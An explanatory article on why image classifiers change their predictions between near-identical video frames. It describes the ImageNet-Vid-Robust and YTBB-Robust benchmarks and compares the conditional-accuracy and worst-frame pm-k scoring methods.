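# How image classifiers behave across near-identical video frames

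## What goes wrong when an image classifier is run on video

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as fox, motorcycle or airplane. Researchers develop most classifiers on still photographs, but engineers also run them on video, one frame at a time. A classifier can then get an object right in one frame and wrong in another that looks the same to a person. Any change in a model's prediction between two such matching frames is usually called flicker.

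*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2021) shows pairs of neighbouring video frames next to the output of a ResNet-152, a widely used type of neural network with 152 layers. The network had been fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled video. The two frames in each pair look almost identical, yet the network's confidence in its answers shifts substantially from one to the other. The classes charted for one pair include squirrel, snake, lizard and turtle, which are clearly different animals. The paper also gives an example from an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object as well as labelling it. The detector labels an animal correctly as a fox in one frame but as a sheep in a nearby frame.

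ResNet-152 had already been fine-tuned on similar footage, so unfamiliarity with video cannot fully explain its errors.

### What a classifier outputs, and what accuracy measures

A classifier takes a grid of pixel values, typically scaled to a standard size such as 224 by 224, and outputs one score for each class. In most designs the scores add up to 100%, so people read them as degrees of confidence. The prediction is the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm uses a large set of labelled photographs to adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the right classes tend to score highest. After that the weights stay fixed.

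A still-image classifier computes its scores from the pixels of one frame, so identical pixels always give identical scores, but two frames with even slightly different pixels are scored in separate calculations. Unlike a person watching a fox cross a field, who does not identify the animal again thirty times a second, the classifier carries no result over from one frame to the next.

Most classifiers in this field were trained on the same photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures sorted under the entries of WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that grew out of the collection, abbreviated ILSVRC. When people say that a model "was trained on ImageNet", they usually mean the 2012 edition,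 ILSVRC-2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels back, so researchers commonly report results on the validation images.

Every image in the ImageNet benchmark has a single label out of 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. The organisers chose the classes so that none contains another, so a photograph cannot be correct both as "dog" and as "whippet". Paid online workers voted on each candidate photograph, and Russakovsky and colleagues found only five mistakes when they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand. The video benchmarks use broader classes such as dog and fox, so switching from one breed to another doesn't count as an error there, as it would on ImageNet.

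Accuracy is the share of test images on which the prediction matches the label. If f(x) is the class that the model predicts for image x, and y is the correct label, then

accuracy = (number of test images with f(x) = y) / (number of test images).

This is also called top-1 accuracy, because only the highest-scoring class counts. The ILSVRC competition mainly used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) define in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* as the proportion of images whose correct class is not among the model's five highest-scoring classes. The studies of flicker use only the top prediction.

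Accuracy on unrelated photographs cannot reveal flicker. Suppose two classifiers each process a hundred videos of equal length. The first misclassifies every frame of twenty videos and no frame of the other eighty. The second misclassifies every fifth frame of all hundred videos. Both are 80% accurate, and a test that draws one frame from each video would give them the same score on average, but only the second flickers. The second is also harder to use for many purposes because every video contains errors, although a user who can wait and take a majority vote over several frames would prefer it.

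### Adversarial examples, corruptions and shifts in the data

Robustness is how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when images change in ways that don't affect the correct answer. Researchers started using video to test it relatively late, and the older tests fall into three groups.

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, slightly and on purpose, so that a particular classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

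x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference. In the best-known example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), such a change turns the prediction from "panda" to "gibbon". The test covers the worst case, meaning the most damaging change within a small pixel bound, and that change is different for every image and every model.

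Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that imitate ordinary damage to pictures, such as noise, blur, weather and compression, and applied them to the ImageNet validation images. The resulting collection, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of synthetic corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions don't depend on which classifier is being tested, so there is no adversary, and the score is an average over them.

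A companion set, ImageNet-P, simulates video by turning each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, with a tiny change at every step. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it tilts or grows brighter. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure flicker by counting how often the prediction changes within a sequence.

The third heading is natural distribution shift. A distribution is the pool of possible images from which a set is drawn, and a shift means that the test images come from a different pool than the training images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if all the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) give an example of a natural shift in *Do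 ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected new, unmodified test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

### Why unmodified video frames make a different test

An error on an unmodified video frame is one that a deployed system would make on that footage. Adversarial examples don't show whether a classifier would fail without an adversary. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) argue in the first version of the ICCV paper that such carefully computed pixel patterns are unlikely to appear in front of a camera by accident.

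It isn't safe to assume that a classifier that resists adversarial examples will also be steady on video. If a sharp edge moves by a single pixel, the pixels along it can change from dark to light. That is far more than an adversarial attack is allowed to change any one pixel, yet the two frames look the same. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the distances between neighbouring frames in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* and found that they mostly fall outside the range that researchers count as adversarial. Experiments are needed to show whether protection inside that range helps outside it.

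Real video exposes a classifier to more varied changes than synthetic corruptions do. A program can apply only the distortions its author thought of, usually one at a time. Between two real frames, an animal shifts its weight while the camera drifts, the focus may wander, and video compression treats the two frames differently. Nobody chooses how much each of these changes contributes. Taori and colleagues similarly argue that natural variation in general has no precise definition because no one made it. Developers can also train a model on a known list of distortions and so do well on that list, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on theirs.

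Video also has an advantage over other natural shifts, because a drop in accuracy is less likely to come from harder images. When accuracy falls on a newly collected set of photographs, the new photographs may just be harder, as Recht and colleagues suggested for their own results. Neighbouring frames show the same object in the same place, a fraction of a second apart. Gu and colleagues go further and say that neighbouring frames are equally difficult to classify, since they come from the same distribution.

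Neighbouring video frames are equally easy to recognise on average, but a particular pair can differ. If a bird turns its head or a hand passes in front of the lens, the second frame is harder to recognise than the first. Human reviewers therefore have to go through the frames and remove pairs that do not look alike, which is laborious and leaves some room for judgement. Even in the remaining pairs, several things change at once, so researchers cannot tell from a wrong prediction which change caused it. To find out, they have to use altered images, where they can change one thing and hold the rest constant.

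### How the evidence accumulated

The first reports mentioned the problem almost in passing. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) is mainly about how compression, resizing and cropping affect a network's output, but it also shows two neighbouring video frames of a fox that a person cannot tell apart. The score for "fox" was 27% on one frame and 63% on the other, so a system that accepts only labels with a score above 50% would miss the fox in the first frame and find it in the second.

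Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, gave a similar case, in which an otter's posture changes very slightly but the score of the correct class drops abruptly. Their paper is also mostly about controlled changes to still images. Shankar and colleagues later described the video evidence in both papers as anecdotal, which seems fair. Authors choose such examples because they are striking, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often.

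Gu and colleagues at Google made the first large measurement in April 2019. They compared twelve network designs on frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a public dataset of about 380,000 short video segments. Nobody had checked that neighbouring frames looked alike, so part of any drop in accuracy they measured could have come from fast movement in the scene.

In June 2019, Shankar and colleagues released two benchmarks, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, for which human reviewers kept only frames that looked alike and had correct labels. They also introduced a stricter score based on a model's worst frame in each group of similar frames. The 2021 ICCV version of the paper tested more models, including one trained on hundreds of millions of images and their accompanying text from the web.

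Taori and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions that included the two video benchmarks. They called the change from a video's reference frame to the model's worst neighbouring frame a consistency shift. Four of the six authors had also worked on the benchmarks, so the test is only partly independent. Gu and colleagues worked separately, though the second benchmark reuses some of the frames they had selected.

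This work raises four questions. The simplest is how much accuracy classifiers lose between one frame and near-identical ones, and the answer depends heavily on the scoring method.

Another question is whether flicker is anything more than ordinary inaccuracy. Every classifier makes mistakes, and some will occur on one frame but not the next, so a model that makes fewer mistakes overall will look steadier for that reason alone. To show that a model or training method is robust in its own right, one has to show that it does better on near-identical frames than would be expected from its accuracy on single frames.

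Engineers had reasons to expect that a small movement would not change a classifier's output. The standard network design applies the same operations at every position in the image, and training normally includes randomly shifted and rescaled crops of each photograph. Azulay and Weiss note that people commonly assumed one or the other would guarantee this stability. Remedies range from training on distorted images to training on far larger collections of images.

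## How the two sets of near-identical frames were built

To measure flicker, researchers need groups of similar-looking frames that show the labeled object. Shankar and colleagues assembled such groups from two existing video collections. *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), the first version of their work, described only ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The December 2019 revision also included YTBB-Robust. They built both sets in nearly the same way, but the YouTube footage used for YTBB-Robust needed an extra step because its labels were incomplete.

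### The source videos and their classes

ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from the 2017 edition of ImageNet-Vid, which researchers commonly use to train object detectors and trackers. ImageNet-Vid has 4,000 training videos and 1,314 validation videos, and Shankar and colleagues drew on the validation videos. Half of the collection's videos last 12 seconds or less, and the median frame rate is 29 frames per second, with a range of 9 to 59. Every frame has labels for whichever of 30 object classes appear in it.

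YTBB-Robust comes from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, which Gu and colleagues had already used. Its labels are much sparser, with one class per frame and one labelled frame per second. The number of classes varies between papers. *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (2017), the paper that introduced the collection, lists 23 object classes plus a "NONE" label, which is why Gu and colleagues count 24 classes in the collection but 23 in their classification task. Shankar and colleagues use 22, probably because ImageNet has no class for one of the 23, "skateboard". Taori and colleagues give 24 classes for the benchmark, which seems to be the original count, including "NONE" and "skateboard".

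An off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 narrow classes, so its answers must be mapped to the broader video classes before they can be scored. The WordNet hierarchy makes this possible because it places nearly all the video classes above ImageNet classes. For example, an answer of "whippet" counts as "dog". According to the first version of the paper, the 30 ImageNet-Vid classes cover 288 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

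The translation works less well for the YouTube footage, whose categories Taori and colleagues describe as poorly aligned with ImageNet's. Gu and colleagues found that twelve ImageNet models lost 27% of accuracy on average on the YouTube task without fine-tuning. This kind of loss already appears on the anchor frames, which are drawn at random, one from each video. The benchmarks measure the further loss between an anchor frame and its neighbours.

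### From a video to a similarity set

For each video, Shankar and colleagues picked an anchor frame and took the ten frames before it and the ten after it as candidates. Anchors near the start or end of a video have fewer candidates. Ten frames last about a third of a second at the usual frame rates. The first version of the paper gives the maximum distance from the anchor as 0.3 seconds, but ten frames take 0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second and more than a second at 9.

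Because each video has one anchor, a long video counts no more than a short one. This also means the test covers a small part of each video, at most 21 of the roughly 350 frames in a 12-second clip.

Four expert annotators then checked the candidates by eye. For the YouTube videos, they first reviewed the anchor frames alone and added any missing labels. Without this step, a model that answered "cat" for a frame showing a dog and a cat would be marked wrong if the dataset listed only the dog. The annotators changed the labels of 834 anchors, 41% of those that ended up in YTBB-Robust, and added an average of 0.5 labels per anchor. Most of these changes added a missing label rather than replacing a wrong one. The annotators then copied the anchor labels to the neighbouring frames, which had none of their own.

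A model gets credit for naming any of the correct classes in a frame, so the benchmark records no error if the model's answer switches from "dog" to "cat" in a frame that shows both.

Next, the annotators looked at each anchor next to each of its neighbours and decided whether the label was right for the pair and whether the two frames were similar. Similarity is a matter of judgement, so Shankar and colleagues trained the annotators to reject a pair if it showed significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature of the object, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. Annotators who weren't sure about the label could mark the pair "unsure".

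The annotators saw one pair of frames at a time rather than the whole clip, because people watching a sequence of pictures can miss large changes between them (change blindness). They then reviewed together every pair that anyone had marked as dissimilar, mislabelled or unsure. They kept a frame only if at least three of the four annotators judged it similar to its anchor.

Pairs that passed the individual review probably had only one person's approval. According to the first version of the paper, annotators individually reviewed 6,500 pairs, about a quarter of the 26,029 pairs for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which suggests that the four annotators divided the work. If so, the group would notice when an annotator had wrongly rejected a pair, but not when one had wrongly approved it. The ICCV paper has no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

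### What the reviewers kept

The review removed about a sixth of the anchor frames and about a fifth of the pairs.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor frames reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchor frames accepted | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Accepted anchors with changed labels | step not needed | 834 (41%) |
| Frame pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Frame pairs accepted | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

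Most of the rejected pairs belonged to videos that dropped out entirely. ImageNet-Vid-Robust lost 205 anchors with about 20 candidates each, which would account for roughly 4,000 of its 4,959 rejected pairs. By this estimate, the annotators removed only around 4% of the neighbouring frames in the videos that stayed in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and around 2% in those that stayed in YTBB-Robust. This fits with the finished similarity sets having a median size of 20 frames, the maximum.

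Shankar and colleagues describe the two benchmarks together as 57,897 images in 3,139 sets. The image count equals the number of accepted pairs, so it appears to include the neighbouring frames but not the anchors. With the anchors, the total would be 61,036.

Taori and colleagues, who used both benchmarks to compare 204 models, give 2,530 images for YTBB-Robust instead of 2,030. The lower number is almost certainly right, and the higher one looks like a one-digit typo. Shankar and colleagues reviewed only 2,467 anchors, so they cannot have accepted 2,530. The total of 3,139 sets also adds up only with 2,030, and the confidence intervals in the ICCV paper fit only that number, since 500 more anchors would make them slightly narrower.

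The figures in the 2020 paper predate a fix to the code that computed accuracy on YTBB-Robust. According to an August 2021 note in the comparison's public code repository, *imagenet testbed*, a bug had caused erratic results for certain models, and the maintainers replaced the stored figures.

### The unreviewed frames of Gu and colleagues

Gu and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. They split the YouTube videos into continuous shots of a single object and drew 56,209 anchor frames, each from a different shot, for both training and testing. They then took the five frames on either side of each anchor at 15 frames per second. Those five frames cover the same third of a second as ten frames at 30 frames per second, but give a model half as many chances to fail.

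No one reviewed the frames, so a frame stayed in the test even if the object had left the picture or was badly blurred. Shankar and colleagues took their YouTube anchors from this set, so the two studies differ mainly in whether people reviewed the frames, how many neighbouring frames were used and how the classifiers were scored.

In the first version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues raised another problem with the YouTube footage. The people who assembled YouTube-BoundingBoxes used neural networks to filter the videos, so the collection may lean towards videos that are easy for such networks. ImageNet-Vid's videos were selected by hand. YTBB-Robust, which Shankar and colleagues built from the YouTube videos, may therefore have the same bias. Human review of the frames can't correct it, because reviewers can remove videos but can't restore the ones the filter left out.

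### Checks on other explanations

Accuracy could drop between an anchor and its neighbours even if the model isn't fragile, because of the class translation, the frame rate, the video compression or real differences between the frames. Shankar and colleagues checked each of these possible causes, mostly with a ResNet-152 they had fine-tuned on video. They compared its accuracy on the anchors alone, called original accuracy, with its pm-10 accuracy, which scores each anchor by the model's worst frame in the similarity set.

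Without human review of the frames, accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust fell 16.2 points, from 80.3% to 64.1%. With review, the reported drop was 14.4 points, although the reported accuracies (84.8% and 70.2%) give 14.6. On YTBB-Robust, the drop was 10.0 points without review and a reported 8.9 with it, although the accuracies with review (92.9% and 84.7%) give 8.2. By either calculation, more than 80% of the drop remained after review. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a lack of robustness and not from large differences between frames.

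That conclusion seems right, but review had a larger effect than the change in points suggests. If the unreviewed figures cover all 1,314 videos, the 16.2-point drop before review represents about 213 videos, and the 14.6-point drop on the remaining 1,109 represents about 162. Review therefore removed 16% of the videos but about a quarter of the failures. The change in points looks smaller because review also removed mislabelled videos. The model tends to be marked wrong on every frame of these videos, so they add nothing to the drop. Errors were also more frequent on frames further from the anchor, and review reduced them most at those distances, which would be expected if the annotators were removing pairs with real movement.

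Translating a model's answers from 1,000 narrow classes into 30 broad ones might make them change more often between near-identical frames. To test this, Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-152, on ImageNet photographs labelled with only the 30 video classes. Its accuracy fell from 61.0% on the anchor frames to 44.9% on the worst frames, a drop of 16.1 points, compared with 15 for an ordinary ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on video, the 30-class model's drop was 17.9 points.

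Ten frames cover less time in a video with a higher frame rate, so the drop in accuracy could depend on frame rate. Three frame rates account for 89% of the videos in ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The drop was 14.0 points at 25 frames per second, 12.8 at 29 and 16.6 at 30. If longer gaps between frames made the test harder, the drop would be largest at 25 frames per second, but it was largest at 30. The gaps at 29 and 30 frames per second are almost the same length, so the difference of nearly four points between them must come from chance or from the videos. The model was also less accurate on the anchors of the 30-frame videos, at 78.3% against about 87% for the others. This check covers a narrow range of frame rates and gives little evidence about the few videos that run at 9 or 59 frames per second.

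Video files save space by storing most frames as changes to other frames. The mp4 files in ImageNet-Vid-Robust have three types of frame. An i-frame does not refer to any other frame, a p-frame reuses parts of earlier frames, and a b-frame reuses parts of both earlier and later ones. Compression can leave faint damage that a person doesn't notice, so a score based on the worst frame might mostly reflect this damage. To check for this, Shankar and colleagues removed one type of frame at a time and scored the ResNet-152 on the rest.

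| Frames used | Anchors | Original accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| Without i-frames | 1,104 | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 |
| Without b-frames | 699 | 85.4% | 73.2% | 12.2 |
| Without p-frames | 415 | 83.9% | 73.7% | 10.2 |

They call these differences modest and conclude that compression is not a significant cause. But the drop shrinks by almost a third without p-frames, which doesn't look modest and, taken at face value, would mean that p-frames cause a good part of the problem.

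A simpler explanation is that removing frames makes every similarity set smaller, which gives the model fewer chances to fail. If a model misclassifies one frame out of twenty, randomly deleting half the frames removes the error half the time, even though the model is no more consistent.

The anchor counts give an estimate of how many frames each removal took away. Removing i-frames eliminated 5 anchors, removing b-frames eliminated 410 and removing p-frames eliminated 694. These add up to exactly 1,109, so the lost anchors must be the ones of the removed type. Since Shankar and colleagues drew the anchors at random, the neighbouring frames probably have a similar mix of about 63% p-frames, 37% b-frames and very few i-frames. The drop was smaller when more frames were removed, as it would be if frame type made no difference.

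This supports the paper's conclusion but doesn't prove it. The same order would appear if p-frames did some harm as well as being the most common type. The 415 anchors left without p-frames are also a different sample of videos, since they come almost entirely from files that use b-frames. A fairer test would delete the same number of frames at random and compare the two drops, but the paper doesn't include one. Only five of the anchors are i-frames, so the data can't show how a model would do on i-frames alone. Compression could still account for some of the drop, but these figures give no reason to think it accounts for most of it.

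### What the design leaves open

Both benchmarks are small compared with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy is about three points either way on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and about two on YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50's original accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, for example, is 67.5%, with an interval from 64.7% to 70.3%. Two models can be compared somewhat more precisely when they are tested on the same videos, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both, but a difference of a point or so between two accuracy drops means little. Results for single classes are much less reliable, since a class may have very few examples. YTBB-Robust, for instance, has four zebra anchors.

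Whether frames counted as similar depended on what four people considered significant motion or blur. A stricter group would have produced smaller sets and probably a smaller drop in accuracy. Review removed only a few percent of the frames in the videos that were kept, so it is hard to know how many more a stricter standard would have removed.

Nobody has reported how well people do on the same worst-frame test. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people are about equally accurate on the original ImageNet photographs and on newly collected ones, but that evidence doesn't cover the video benchmarks. The annotators' approval of a pair doesn't show how well people would do either, because they checked a label they were given with both frames in view, which is easier than naming the object in a single frame.

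A human score would matter because one wrong frame fails the whole set in a worst-frame test. A person who labelled each frame separately with 99% accuracy, and whose mistakes were independent, would get all twenty frames of a set right only about 82% of the time. People's mistakes on near-identical pictures are probably not independent, so the real human drop is probably much smaller, but it may not be zero.

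## Two ways of scoring frame-to-frame robustness

Flicker looks much less serious on the milder score that Gu and colleagues used than on the benchmarks' worst-frame score. The best classifiers lose about 3% of their accuracy on nearby frames by the milder score, while drops of around 15 points are common by the worst-frame score.

### Conditional accuracy

Gu and colleagues measure how often a classifier that gets one frame right also gets a neighbouring frame right. They write this as a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened:

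conditional accuracy = P( f(neighbour) = y | f(anchor) = y ).

To estimate a model's conditional accuracy, we take the anchor frames it classifies correctly and calculate the share for which it also correctly classifies the frame a fixed time away in the same video. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 anchors right, and also gets the neighbouring frame right in 873 of those 900 videos, its conditional accuracy is 97%.

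Each measurement uses one exact distance between frames. Gu and colleagues measure at five distances, from 67 to 333 milliseconds, and average the results to get a single figure for each model. The definition also works if an altered copy of the anchor replaces the neighbouring frame, so they could compare video with ten synthetic distortions on the same scale.

The difference between accuracy on the anchors and accuracy on the neighbours is a simpler score, but it is close to zero for almost any model because neighbouring frames are equally hard on average. Suppose the model in the example loses 27 videos between the anchor and the neighbour, and gains 27 others that it had got wrong. Its accuracy is 90% on both frames, although 54 of its answers changed between right and wrong. Conditional accuracy avoids this problem because it ignores the gains. Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract accuracies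 in a similar way for corrupted images, where it makes sense because corruption makes a picture harder to recognise.

One drawback is that each model is scored on a slightly different set of videos, since only the anchors it classified correctly count. A weak model's score comes mainly from the easier videos.

### pm-k accuracy

The letters "pm" stand for plus or minus, so pm-10 covers the frames up to ten positions before and after the anchor. Shankar and colleagues define the score as

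pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ max { L(f(b), yᵢ) : b in Sₖ(aᵢ) }.

Here N is the number of anchors, aᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its label and Sₖ(aᵢ) is its similarity set. L is 0 if the prediction for frame b is correct and 1 if it is wrong, so the maximum over a set is 1 if the model gets any frame in it wrong. The sum counts the videos with at least one error, and pm-k accuracy is the share of videos without one. The worst frame can differ between models. For example, one may fail three frames before the anchor and another eight frames after it.

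This score closely resembles the one researchers use to measure resistance to adversarial examples. If Sₖ(aᵢ) contained every image within a small pixel bound of the anchor, the formula would give adversarial accuracy. The frame score is easier to compute because each set has at most 20 frames, so a computer can check them all. Nobody can check every image within a pixel bound, so researchers search for one that the model misclassifies and may miss it, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Shankar and colleagues also use a version of the score for object detectors.

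The formula leaves unclear whether the anchor belongs to its own similarity set. Shankar and colleagues describe the set as a subset of the 2k frames next to the anchor, which would leave the anchor out. But in a table caption in the December 2019 version, they call accuracy on the anchors "pm-0", and at k = 0 the set would be empty unless it included the anchor. The documentation of *imagenet testbed* doesn't settle the question.

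The answer matters only for videos in which the model gets the anchor wrong and every neighbour right, which count as successes if the anchor is left out. There can't be many of these, because the anchor is a random frame and should be the only wrong frame in its group no more often than any one of its 20 neighbours. Even if every failure behind the fine-tuned ResNet-152's 14.6-point drop involved just one wrong neighbour, videos in which only the anchor is wrong would account for less than one point.

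### Why one score gives 3% and the other 15 points

The 3% is Shankar and colleagues' summary of how much accuracy the best classifiers in the earlier study lost on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. They attribute the gap between the studies mainly to the earlier study's less stringent metric. Conditional accuracy scores one frame at a time, while pm-10 accuracy counts the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 nearby frames.

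The footage and the models also contribute to the gap. Gu and colleagues trained all their models on YouTube frames, while the drops of around 15 points come from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Fine-tuned models on YTBB-Robust are a closer comparison. There, a fine-tuned Inception-ResNet-V2, the most accurate design in the study by Gu and colleagues, falls from 91.3% to 79.0%, a drop of 12.3 points. Fine-tuned ResNet-152 drops by 8.2 points. The figures to reconcile are therefore about 3% and about 8 to 12 points.

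The units also differ slightly. A conditional loss is a share of the anchors that the model got right, while a drop in points is a share of all anchors. For Inception-ResNet-V2, a drop of 12.3 points from 91.3 is a loss of 13.5% of the correct anchors, which makes the gap a little wider. Human review can't explain the gap either, because Gu and colleagues didn't use it, and that should have made their measured loss larger.

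Shankar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two groups of videos that have the same conditional accuracy but very different pm-k accuracy. Suppose each group has ten videos, and we look at the ten frames after each anchor. The model classifies every anchor correctly.

- In the "clustered" group, the model gets all ten neighbours wrong in one video and makes no errors in the other nine.
- In the "scattered" group, it makes one error in every video, each at a different distance: on the first neighbour in one video, on the second neighbour in another, and so on.

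The model gets nine out of ten neighbours right at every distance in both groups, so its conditional accuracy is 90% for each. But its pm-10 accuracy is 90% for the clustered group and 0% for the scattered group.

### How small an error rate can produce the drop

The calculation for an imagined human labeller works for classifiers too: a small error rate per frame is enough to reproduce the fine-tuned ResNet-152's fall from 84.8% to 70.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Suppose that each of the 20 neighbours of a correct anchor has a 0.94% chance of a wrong prediction, independently of the others. The model gets all 20 right with probability 0.9906²⁰, or about 0.828, so

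pm-10 accuracy = 0.848 × 0.9906²⁰ ≈ 0.702.

A model that is right on 99% of the neighbouring frames could still show the measured drop of 14.6 points.

Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring frames share most of their content. A blur or awkward pose that causes an error in one frame usually lasts for several more. Some videos are also harder than others. A half-hidden dog, for example, may cause many more errors than a large one in the middle of the picture. Shankar and colleagues found that errors become more common with distance from the anchor frame, whereas independent errors that were equally likely in every frame would be as common one frame away as ten.

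A slightly more realistic calculation lets errors come in runs. Suppose the model has a fixed chance of getting the next frame wrong after a correct one, and a fixed chance of recovering after a wrong one. The arithmetic for pm-10 stays the same, but the 0.94% is now the chance that a run of errors starts right after a correct frame. At 30 frames per second, a run starts about once in every 3.5 seconds of correct predictions. For overall accuracy to stay at 84.8%, runs have to end as often as they start, which makes the average run about 19 frames long. The model would then be wrong on 7.2% of the frames ten positions from a correct anchor.

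The table compares these two cases with an extreme one, in which the model gets either all 20 neighbours right or all 20 wrong.

| How the errors fall | pm-10 accuracy | Conditional accuracy ten frames away |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 70.2% | 99.1% |
| In runs of about 19 frames | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| On all 20 neighbours or none | 70.2% | 82.8% |

A pm-10 drop alone is a poor measure of how many frames a model gets wrong, because the same drop can come from rare, brief errors or from errors that last for the whole set.

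The calculation with runs also largely reconciles the two studies, because it shows that a loss of 3% and a drop of 8 points can describe the same model. For ResNet-152 on YTBB-Robust, whose accuracy falls from 92.9% to 84.7%, it gives a conditional loss of 3.5% ten frames from the anchor. For Inception-ResNet-V2 it gives 5.0%. Both are near the 3% that Gu and colleagues' best models lost over a similar stretch of time. Neither paper makes this calculation, and it treats all videos as equally difficult, so the match is only rough.

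### What happens as k grows

pm-k accuracy can only fall or stay level as k grows, because a larger k adds frames to each set and removes none. Shankar and colleagues plot it for values of k up to ten. With the ResNet-152 figures, the formula above would give 83.2% at k = 1, 77.2% at k = 5 and 70.2% at k = 10, although only the last of these matches a measurement. A pm-k figure therefore means little unless k is known, and the choice of ten is a convention. With k = 5, the same model would probably show a drop roughly half as large.

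Plotting pm-k accuracy against k can't show whether errors are independent or come in runs, because the two calculations give exactly the same curve. Conditional accuracy can, because it would be the same at every distance if errors were independent but would fall with distance if they came in runs. Gu and colleagues found that it falls, with two frames close together in time more likely to both be correct than two frames further apart, which fits errors that last for several frames.

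### Scoring every model on the same frames

Because pm-k accuracy uses each model's own worst frame, different models can be scored on different frames. Shankar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one set of frames for all models. For each anchor, they chose the neighbour that the most models had misclassified. The drop in accuracy was smaller than with per-model worst frames, but still substantial.

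The drop was smaller, as expected, because a model no longer fails a video through an error that few other models make. But it was still large, so classifiers must tend to fail on the same frames. If they failed on unrelated frames, a frame that was hard for the other models would be little harder for any given model than a random neighbouring frame, and the drop would nearly vanish.

This could happen for two reasons. Those frames may be harder to recognise for reasons the reviewers missed or thought too slight to matter, in which case people might also do worse on them. Or the models may share a weakness, which is plausible because nearly all of them were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The fixed-frame test can't distinguish between these explanations.

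### Which score to prefer

The worst-frame score suits a system that acts on each frame as it arrives, because a single wrong label may trigger the wrong action. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing predictions over time reduces flicker in recorded video, but they argue that it works less well on live video and adds a delay that may be too long for a vehicle. An average can make single-frame errors look negligible. For example, a conditional accuracy of 99% means a 1% chance of a new error in each frame, or one every few seconds at 30 frames per second. pm-10 accuracy comes close to measuring what the engineer of such a system needs to know, which is how often the model gets through about 0.7 seconds without a mistake.

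The average is a better measure of how a model typically behaves. A program that searches old footage for animals needs to be right on most frames, and one wrong frame matters little. pm-k accuracy gives a set with one wrong frame the same score as a set with 20. In the example with two groups, pm-k accuracy is much higher for the clustered group, although a majority vote would correct the errors only in the scattered group.

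Conditional accuracy also has practical advantages. It doesn't fall merely because a set contains more frames, so researchers can compare studies that used different numbers of neighbours at the same time distance. It is less sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly approve one frame out of 20, the model may fail the whole set on pm-10, but the average over all frames barely changes.

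Reporting the worst-frame result as a drop in percentage points can also make models look equally robust when one loses a larger share of its accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, an ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 67.5% to 52.5%, and a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered contrast falls from 38.3% to 23.3%. Both drop 15.0 points, but the first loses 22% of its original accuracy and the second loses 39%.

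Gu and colleagues think a similar effect explains their disagreement with Hendrycks and Dietterich, who concluded from differences in accuracy that robustness is largely unrelated to accuracy. When Gu and colleagues used conditional accuracy instead, they found that more accurate models were also more robust, both on video and on several synthetic colour changes. Both results hold, and they don't contradict each other because the two studies measured robustness differently.

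### Would any imperfect model fail a worst-of-20 test?

The main objection to pm-10 accuracy is that it drops for any model that makes mistakes. Independent errors at a rate below 1% per frame would produce the whole drop seen in the best fine-tuned ResNet-152. So a large drop doesn't by itself show that classifiers are especially weak on video.

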